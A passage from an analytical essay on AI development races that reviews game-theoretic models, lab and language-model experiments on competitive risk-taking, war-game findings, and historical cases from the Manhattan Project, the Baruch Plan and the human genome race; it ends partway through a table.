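Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator, because this shortens the lag. Their calculation assumes that a system brings neither profit nor danger until it is released. If a company's unreleased model could cause a disaster, the company would also need monitoring for that reason.

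*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to keep the frontier within a definite limit. In several versions of the model, this limit is close to where a monopolist would have stopped, so a rival adds little danger. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing.

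They then suppose that each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, the firms may stop immediately or never, and quicker detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain. A firm that knows it will soon hear of its rival's stop can wait and stop second, but if both wait, neither stops. An immediate stop becomes sustainable again only when detection is faster still.

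### The Suicide Region and the Saviour's Trap

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a greater hazard makes firms more willing to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about a race in which the first firm to deploy takes the whole prize.

Suppose the prize is worth *V* and deploying the system costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, each player loses *D*. The player that deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, while the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The difference is *πV* − *I*. *D* cancels because both players suffer equally from a disaster, so its size doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow.

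Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 62.5. The "suicide region" lies between these two values. With a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10, but it deploys anyway because a follower would expect to lose 40. Doubling *D* leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 112.5, so the region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

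The paper also quantifies the "Saviour's Trap". A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's gains a saviour premium of *D* × (*π*self − *π*rival) from deploying first. If the player puts its chance of safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.78, the premium is 4, and the player deploys once the prize is worth 7.5, rather than the 12.5 required without the premium. If *D* doubles, a prize of 2.5 is enough. At the original *D* of 200, a difference of five percentage points would lead the player to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing to it.

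The people who most fear a disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry if they also trust themselves more than their rivals. The paper gives Amodei, Altman and Musk as examples of leaders who have justified building AI this way.

If a rival is about to deploy a worse system, deploying first does reduce the danger, but the rush to do so causes harm. Two developers may each rush because they believe they are the safer one, though they cannot both be right. Suppose safety research makes a system 45 per cent likely to be safe after two years and 70 per cent likely after four. If the two developers frighten each other into deploying after two years instead of four, they lose 25 percentage points of safety, when the difference between them may be only two or five points.

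The argument's weak point is its assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway, at once and with the same danger. If the rival would do so only half the time, holding back would avoid half the expected disaster, and the prize at which a player deploys would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. Doubling *D* would raise it further, to 62.5, because the size of the disaster matters again once restraint has some chance of preventing it.

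The Saviour's Trap partly acknowledges this in discussing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. It explains that the RAND players choose before the race begins, whereas its own are already racing. The paper therefore describes the last stage of a race better than the earlier years, when developers can still see and respond to each other's moves.

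The paper proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2*D*, which nobody could post if *D* is global ruin. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser, who would have to receive about 44 per cent of it in the example where *D* is 200.

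### How far ahead, and who knows it

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely.

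Whether a lead makes the race safer depends on the state that is behind. If that state can tolerate losing, or if its cruder technology has little chance of working, it waits, and the race is safer than if the two were level. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough to win, it takes more risk, and the leader may do the same to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Such a laggard would take less risk if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance from a version of the technology it understood.

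A careful developer's lead therefore does not guarantee safety. It works well against rivals that don't much mind losing, or that are so far behind that they give up. It is most dangerous against a hostile rival that is behind but could still win. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, suggests a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether this bargain can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

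Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the overall risk. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology while each attempt carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If researchers bring that chance below about 17 per cent, both states use that version at every stage and the overall risk jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the risk. This complicates the hopeful result about *g*, because a partial safety advance can make a technology just safe enough that people choose to use it. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so a real race could turn out worse.

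Competitors' knowledge of each other also matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The better-performing of two states is more likely to win, but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

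When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m*, which measures how much a small lead matters, is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races that small leads can decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more late in a race, when developers know what works.

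They cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model only loosely, since the two sides were stockpiling a weapon, not competing to finish first.

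Their results seem to conflict with the case for embedded evaluators, but the states in their model choose their precautions only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't use what they learn to reward restraint. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed pace might give its rivals the information they need for pacing, without revealing how close they were to overtaking it.

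If a disaster can come from the loser's system as well as the winner's, each state takes fewer precautions, because it controls less of the total danger. With no information about capabilities, an enmity of 0.9 and equal weight on both systems, precautions can fall to 55 per cent of their level when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A state that strongly fears disaster also takes fewer precautions when racing a reckless rival than when racing one like itself, so a developer that starts out more concerned about safety may not stay as careful in a race with one that lacks that concern.

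### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players, though the limit on the frontier in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms, and Stafford and colleagues' main results extend to three or more states. Nobody has shown that the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would work among five companies. To punish one company for racing, the other four would have to race too, and they might prefer to overlook a small breach.

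The two firms in that model also agree on the hazard and on where the safety line is, but real developers disagree widely about both. If one firm in the worked example believes the hazard is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.08, the first values joint racing at 4 and would like to pace, while the second values it at 5.6 and will race. The more optimistic firm then decides for both, whether or not it is right, as in the unilateralist's curse.

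In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. At a hazard of 0.05, both firms in the example prefer to race. A firm would prefer joint pacing if it counted the harm to other people as equal to more than about twelve years of its current profit. The firms could pace if both weighed the harm this way, but if only one did, its rival would still race, since racing guarantees it a payoff of 6.7.

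The careful firm would then choose between racing alongside its rival, for a profit of 6.7, and pacing alone, for a profit of 2.5. The chance of disaster is the same either way, because the rival sets the frontier. The careful firm's concern for society therefore cancels out, just as *D* did in the suicide region, and it races too. To do better, it would have to change something the model holds fixed, such as the speed of safety research, the rival's view of the danger, or the law.

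These models include states only as competitors, if at all. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments want security as well as profit and can threaten to sabotage each other's data centres. A government can also fine companies for racing, though not developers in other countries. Such fines would make pacing attractive at hazards where it would not otherwise be in a company's interest.

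## Experiments on competition, risk and leading by example

The firms in the dynamic models calculate exactly how to respond to a rival. Real people may be less exact, more generous or more easily frightened. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to race each other and recorded when they cut corners on safety.

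### A race between two players

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a race for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

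Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

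The table works out a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

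At the two higher risks, players do far better if both always play Safe than if both always play Unsafe. But a player can beat an always-Safe rival by making just one Unsafe move, with little risk because the other eight moves are Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the rate was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

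They added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups in a simple comparison. However, 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

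The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Such findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern is that a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the odds were about 80 per cent higher. In the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, they were only about 30 per cent higher, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

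The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which only one player chose Unsafe, that player was slightly more likely to choose it again if ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that every move depends on the whole race before it, so these figures do not show that one move caused the next.

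A setback in this race hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and people who never entered the race. So the experiment cannot show whether people take more care when their shortcuts endanger others. It gives modest evidence that people respond to a rival's shortcut by taking one themselves. But if they are responding to the rival's last move, they may also hold back after a rival does.

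### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested seven language models in the two-player race, with each model playing a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17 per cent), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

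Players with similar averages can still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's runs fitted none of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's runs fell into two of them. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, while people played almost the same way at 60 per cent as at 90 per cent. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5-nano did.

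In the models tested on this, changing the instructions from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent.

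They also ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, contrary to what most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. But adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone chooses Safe in a round, each player earns 1 point in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race. The results therefore can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor. Neither experiment put more than two people in a race.

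### Whether others follow a good example

Economists have a standard experiment for testing whether one person's example leads a group to contribute more. In a typical version, each of four players receives 25 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. A selfish player gives nothing and ends with at least 25. If everyone gave everything, each would end with 40.

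The experimenter adds a leader by having one player contribute first and showing that contribution to the others before they decide. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) found in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* that groups contributed more with such a leader, and more still if the leader could exclude a member. When groups had to appoint a leader themselves, only a minority managed to, although groups with leaders earned much more.

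In *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, Rivas and Sutter (2008) compare some of those data with new experiments they ran. The table shows what share of their tokens players contributed, on average, over sixteen rounds.

| Arrangement | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No leader | 40% |
| Experimenter decides who goes first | 35% |
| Leader gives last | 44% |
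| Leader gives first and can reward one follower | 57% |
| Any member may volunteer to go first | 63% |
| Leader gives first and can exclude one follower from the next round | 83% |

An excluded follower lost a share of the next round's pot, and the rest of the group lost a possible contributor. The leaders mostly excluded people who gave less than the rest. Contributions stayed high for all sixteen rounds in groups whose leader could exclude people, but declined in groups that had no leader or whose leader could only give rewards.

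The comparison between volunteers and appointed leaders should encourage mission-driven developers, since they chose their role. Rivas and Sutter recorded who had volunteered in each round, then made the players in the same positions in other groups go first. Those groups gave no more than groups without a leader. A voluntary sacrifice may persuade people when an assigned one doesn't. Or the volunteers may have been generous people, while the assigned leaders were a mix and often set a poor example.

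Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, combined data on 369 groups from 14 experiments that chose leaders at random. Having a leader increased contributions, and the effect lasted. But followers gave less than their leaders, so the leaders ended up with less money than their followers. Suppose four players without a leader would each give 10 tokens and end with 31. If a leader gives 20 and the three followers respond by giving 15 each, the followers end with 36 and the leader still has 31.

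Followers also respond less well when they have different amounts to gain. In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020), two of the four group members received twice as much from the pot as the others, and appointing a leader made little difference. Volunteer leaders with less to gain did raise contributions, but other members exploited them, and members with less to gain volunteered less as the rounds went on. Yu and Kocher think the members disagreed about what a fair contribution was. AI companies could easily have the same disagreement, since a company with one product and a company with many would lose different amounts by slowing down.

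Yu and Kocher list six other studies in which a leader's effect was weak or not significant. They also cite an experiment by Cartwright and colleagues on a weakest-link game, in which leading by example had only a limited effect. That result is discouraging for dangers such as misuse.

A leader in these experiments loses some money but starts the next round on equal terms. A company that slows down for safety may fall behind, and a rival that refuses to follow may win the whole market. The experiments therefore probably make following look easier than it would be in a race. The arrangement that worked best also depended on the power to exclude others, and a careful company cannot shut its rivals out of the industry. A government could come closer, for example by refusing a licence.

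### Catastrophes with a known or hidden threshold

In those experiments, each extra token contributed brought the same benefit. In other experiments, players had to reach a particular total to prevent a disaster. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Ten players each have 30 tokens and can put up to 10 of them into a common fund. If the fund does not reach 50, each player loses 20 tokens.

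If the other nine have paid 45 in total, the tenth player can pay 5 to save 20, so even a selfish person will pay. The only difficulty is that nobody wants to pay unless the others do. But suppose the required total could be anything from 1 to 100, with equal probability. One more token now lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 2 tokens to the group but only 0.2 to the person who pays, so selfish players pay nothing and the disaster is certain.

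Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem in the laboratory. When players knew where the threshold was, groups were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. They still cooperated when they did not know how severe the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

The amount of uncertainty matters too. If the required total in the example could lie anywhere in a range of ten tokens, each token paid within that range would lower the risk by ten percentage points and be worth 2 to the person paying. If the range were twenty tokens wide, each token would lower the risk by only five points and be worth 1, which changes the balance. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and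 found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near it.

Nobody knows exactly where AI becomes dangerous, and these experiments suggest that this uncertainty could break an agreement between developers even if all of them feared the same disaster. Better ways of measuring when a system becomes dangerous might do more for cooperation than more warnings about how bad the disaster would be. Agreeing on a limit may not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that their result explains why countries adopt a shared climate goal and then behave "as if they were blind to this risk".

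Unlike developers in an AI race, the players in the threshold experiments also had no prize for finishing first, so cooperation among developers could fail even when everyone knows where the threshold is.

### Playing out an AI race

War games let players spy, make treaties and start wars, which these experiments rule out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as the United States, China and large AI companies that all want to build radically transformative AI. The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, as the three lead facilitators recalled them to an independent interviewer.

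In most games, the companies raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

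The games are most useful for showing dangers that simpler models omit. A developer's lead is worth less if rivals can steal its work, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across the games. A large lead also provoked attacks. People who want a careful company or country to be far ahead have to explain how it would protect its lead and what its rivals would do when they saw they were losing.

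The games cannot show how likely any of this is. Their rules start players in race-like conditions, so it is unsurprising that they race. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may lead players to expect a dramatic ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of the two main parties, so their portrayal of China's leaders should be trusted even less. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier account of the game, more modestly presents role-play as a way to explore plausible futures, identify important decisions and educate people.

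### From volunteers to companies and governments

The stakes in the laboratory were tiny. The prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's race was worth £2, and a player who lost everything still kept a fixed payment of £2 for taking part. People may therefore have been more reckless than executives would be with a company, or more generous with tokens than a firm would be with billions in revenue.

The samples are also narrow. Ten of the fourteen experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin combined took place in Germany. But for AI companies, nationality probably matters less than how people become leaders. Founders chose to enter the race, and investors chose to back them. Experiments with volunteer leaders resemble this more closely than those with randomly appointed leaders, but there are fewer of them and their results conflict.

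An experimental subject also answers to nobody. A company's chief executive has a board, investors and staff, any of whom may push for more speed or more care. A head of government may leave office before an agreement has time to work. People who return favours in an experiment may not do so when they lead a company or a government.

Players could usually see what the others had done as soon as a round ended. AI companies can read each other's published safety policies, but they cannot easily see how much care goes into an unreleased model. A leader's example is harder to follow and easier to doubt when nobody can check it. Companies do have some advantages over the players, most of whom were anonymous and could not make binding promises. Executives can meet, sign contracts and ask governments to enforce them.

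These differences make it unwise to predict what AI companies will do from the size of any laboratory effect. It is more reasonable to expect some rivals to respond to a careful company's example, but to do less than the company itself. A test closer to the AI case would put several people in a race where one player's disaster hurts everyone, and commit a randomly chosen player to Safe in half of the races. Comparing the two halves would directly measure the counterfactual effect of one careful competitor.

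## Historical cases of one project ahead: the atomic bomb and the human genome

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed that losing the race could mean losing a world war. They reasoned that somebody would build the weapon, that Nazi Germany had a head start, and that it would be better for a less dangerous government to build it first. The founders of safety-minded AI companies reason in much the same way today.

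### Racing a rival that had dropped out

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. By April 1939 French physicists had published measurements showing that each split released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. At the end of that month, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office started a nuclear project (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). In August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme.

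Their fear was reasonable, but the United States acted on it slowly. For more than two years, a small and badly managed committee ran the work. When British scientists sent their latest results in 1941, the head of the programme filed the report away without showing it to his own scientists. Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort until that October.

In June 1942 Germany decided against a large atomic bomb programme. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began from mistaken beliefs, German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories also needed the workers and raw materials, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. German physicists continued their research on a much smaller scale.

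The Americans did not know this. They spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three, so they spent nearly all the money after the rival they feared had left the race. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of national income and employed one in every 500 American workers.

The Allies sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, into Europe to look for German atomic research, but only late in the war. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientists read the papers of German physicists and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

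### Why almost everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, whose decision to confide in his colleagues had helped to start the British project, was by then working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter a German one. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a passage from his 1985 essay in which he says he never imagined using the bomb, "not even against the Germans".

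In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

Late in 1944, Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave the Manhattan Project. Security officers responded with a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They soon conceded that the dossier was worthless, but they forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

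Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He wrote that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most scientists, he adds, had no moral scruples about the work and left its use to other people. Rotblat had left the project and was writing forty years later, and he may be too hard on those who stayed. Still, the reason many of them had come to Los Alamos no longer applied before the bomb was ready, and the work continued without a pause.

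Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later. About 140,000 people died in Hiroshima within five months, and Ord puts the deaths in Nagasaki at roughly 60 per cent of that.

The scientists had little say in this. Roosevelt had given nuclear policy to a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush had told the physicists not to discuss it. Four leading physicists looked for a harmless demonstration that would convince Japan to surrender, but reluctantly concluded that none would work. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had refused clear surrender terms. The petition went through James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that month and opposed it, and Truman never saw it.

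Officials argued that an invasion of Japan would kill far more people than the bombs. Some also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a role in the peace settlement, and Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if $2 billion had bought nothing. None of these reasons concerned stopping Hitler. A founder who joins a race to keep a technology from a particular rival may likewise find that others decide how to use it once it exists.

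### What the four-year lead bought

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The dates below come from Ord and count the 1955 test as the first Soviet fusion bomb, because the 1953 test got most of its energy from fission.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years behind | First fusion bomb | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
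| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

For those four years the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. It used the bomb in one war, and its planners then relied on it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe while American troops went home. No one can know whether it did, because Stalin may never have intended to invade. The bomb was a disappointing bargaining tool. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Byrnes came to support international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

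American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. Bush and James Conant warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves and many others thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium. The 1949 test took most American intelligence and military planners by surprise. A country that thinks it has plenty of time is unlikely to use its lead to take precautions. Zaidi and Dafoe count overconfidence about the lead among the reasons why few policymakers worried enough about an arms race.

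Soviet spies had shortened the American lead. By one estimate they sent home 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, and Ord reports that historians often credit them with saving the Soviet Union one or two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees that espionage helped, but argues that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years anyway. Ord concludes from the espionage that even an AI company with security as tight as at Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals within two months to two years, so it can't plan to race ahead and leave its safety research until the end.

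*Are you really in a race?* argues that the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because the United States would have been unlikely to spend so much on them in peacetime. Without the project, governments might have negotiated over the bomb after Stalin's death in March 1953, with a better chance of agreement.

The decade is a guess, and probably too high. Britain had a serious project before it joined the American one, and Soviet spies were reporting on Western work from 1941. But the American bomb also sped up later bomb projects. Stalin launched his crash programme in August 1945, so the Soviet date of 1949 doesn't show when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without Hiroshima.

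The decision of 1939 was still reasonable, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster and was worth guarding against even though it never happened. But the Allies needed this protection for less time than they thought, and they could have learned this sooner by looking harder, so continuing after 1944 needed a different justification.

### The Baruch Plan

A country with a monopoly can try to keep others from building the same weapon by force or by agreement. The United States tried agreement within a year of the first test. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for international control, and in June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

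Baruch's speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposes an International Atomic Development Authority, a forerunner of today's proposals for a joint AI project. The Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than any government trying to cheat.

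This arrangement was meant to make checking easy. A government would break the rules just by having a uranium enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what it intended to do with the plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Punishment would follow quickly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

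Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining strength was that Americans did not know about their uranium or their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to reveal both at once. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any deal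 that eliminated American weapons without a guarantee against Soviet ones.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms hold back because each would soon see if the other did not. The United States wanted to observe the Soviet Union that closely, but Stalin regarded foreign inspectors as a danger in themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

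The public argument was mostly about the veto. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Critics in Washington also thought it was pointless, because if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act with or without a veto.

Soviet documents give little reason to think that a better American offer would have succeeded. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, reports that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any control at all. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed, but the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

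At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the proposals in the Security Council, so the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947" (OSTI, *international control*). The number of bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 that year to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several of its causes would each have been enough to produce it. Approaching the Soviets earlier might have had a better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, and Churchill refused. Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose by telling them, because Soviet spies already knew about the bomb, but he doubts anyone can say whether doing so would have prevented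 the Cold War.

### The race for the genome

People did not fear the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, as they feared the bomb. The two projects that raced to sequence it disagreed about who should control the results.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project started in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998, Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. According to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013), the public project then moved its finishing date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that, although it had originally aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

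Many observers at the time credited Celera with the public project's faster schedule. They were probably right, given how soon the new plan followed, but the public project might have sped up anyway. The rivalry also lowered the standard of the work, which did little harm because scientists could fill in the gaps in the DNA sequence later. An unsafe AI system, however, might do its damage before anyone could correct it.

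The two projects had different rules about data. The Bermuda rules, which the largest public laboratories adopted in 1996, required scientists to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera let anyone look at its data and let academics use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

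Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they paid anyway because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

### What it cost to have Celera first

Williams measured the effect of these rules on later research. Celera sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes before the public project did, and Celera's restrictions covered them for up to two years. She compared these genes with the 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001.

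| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
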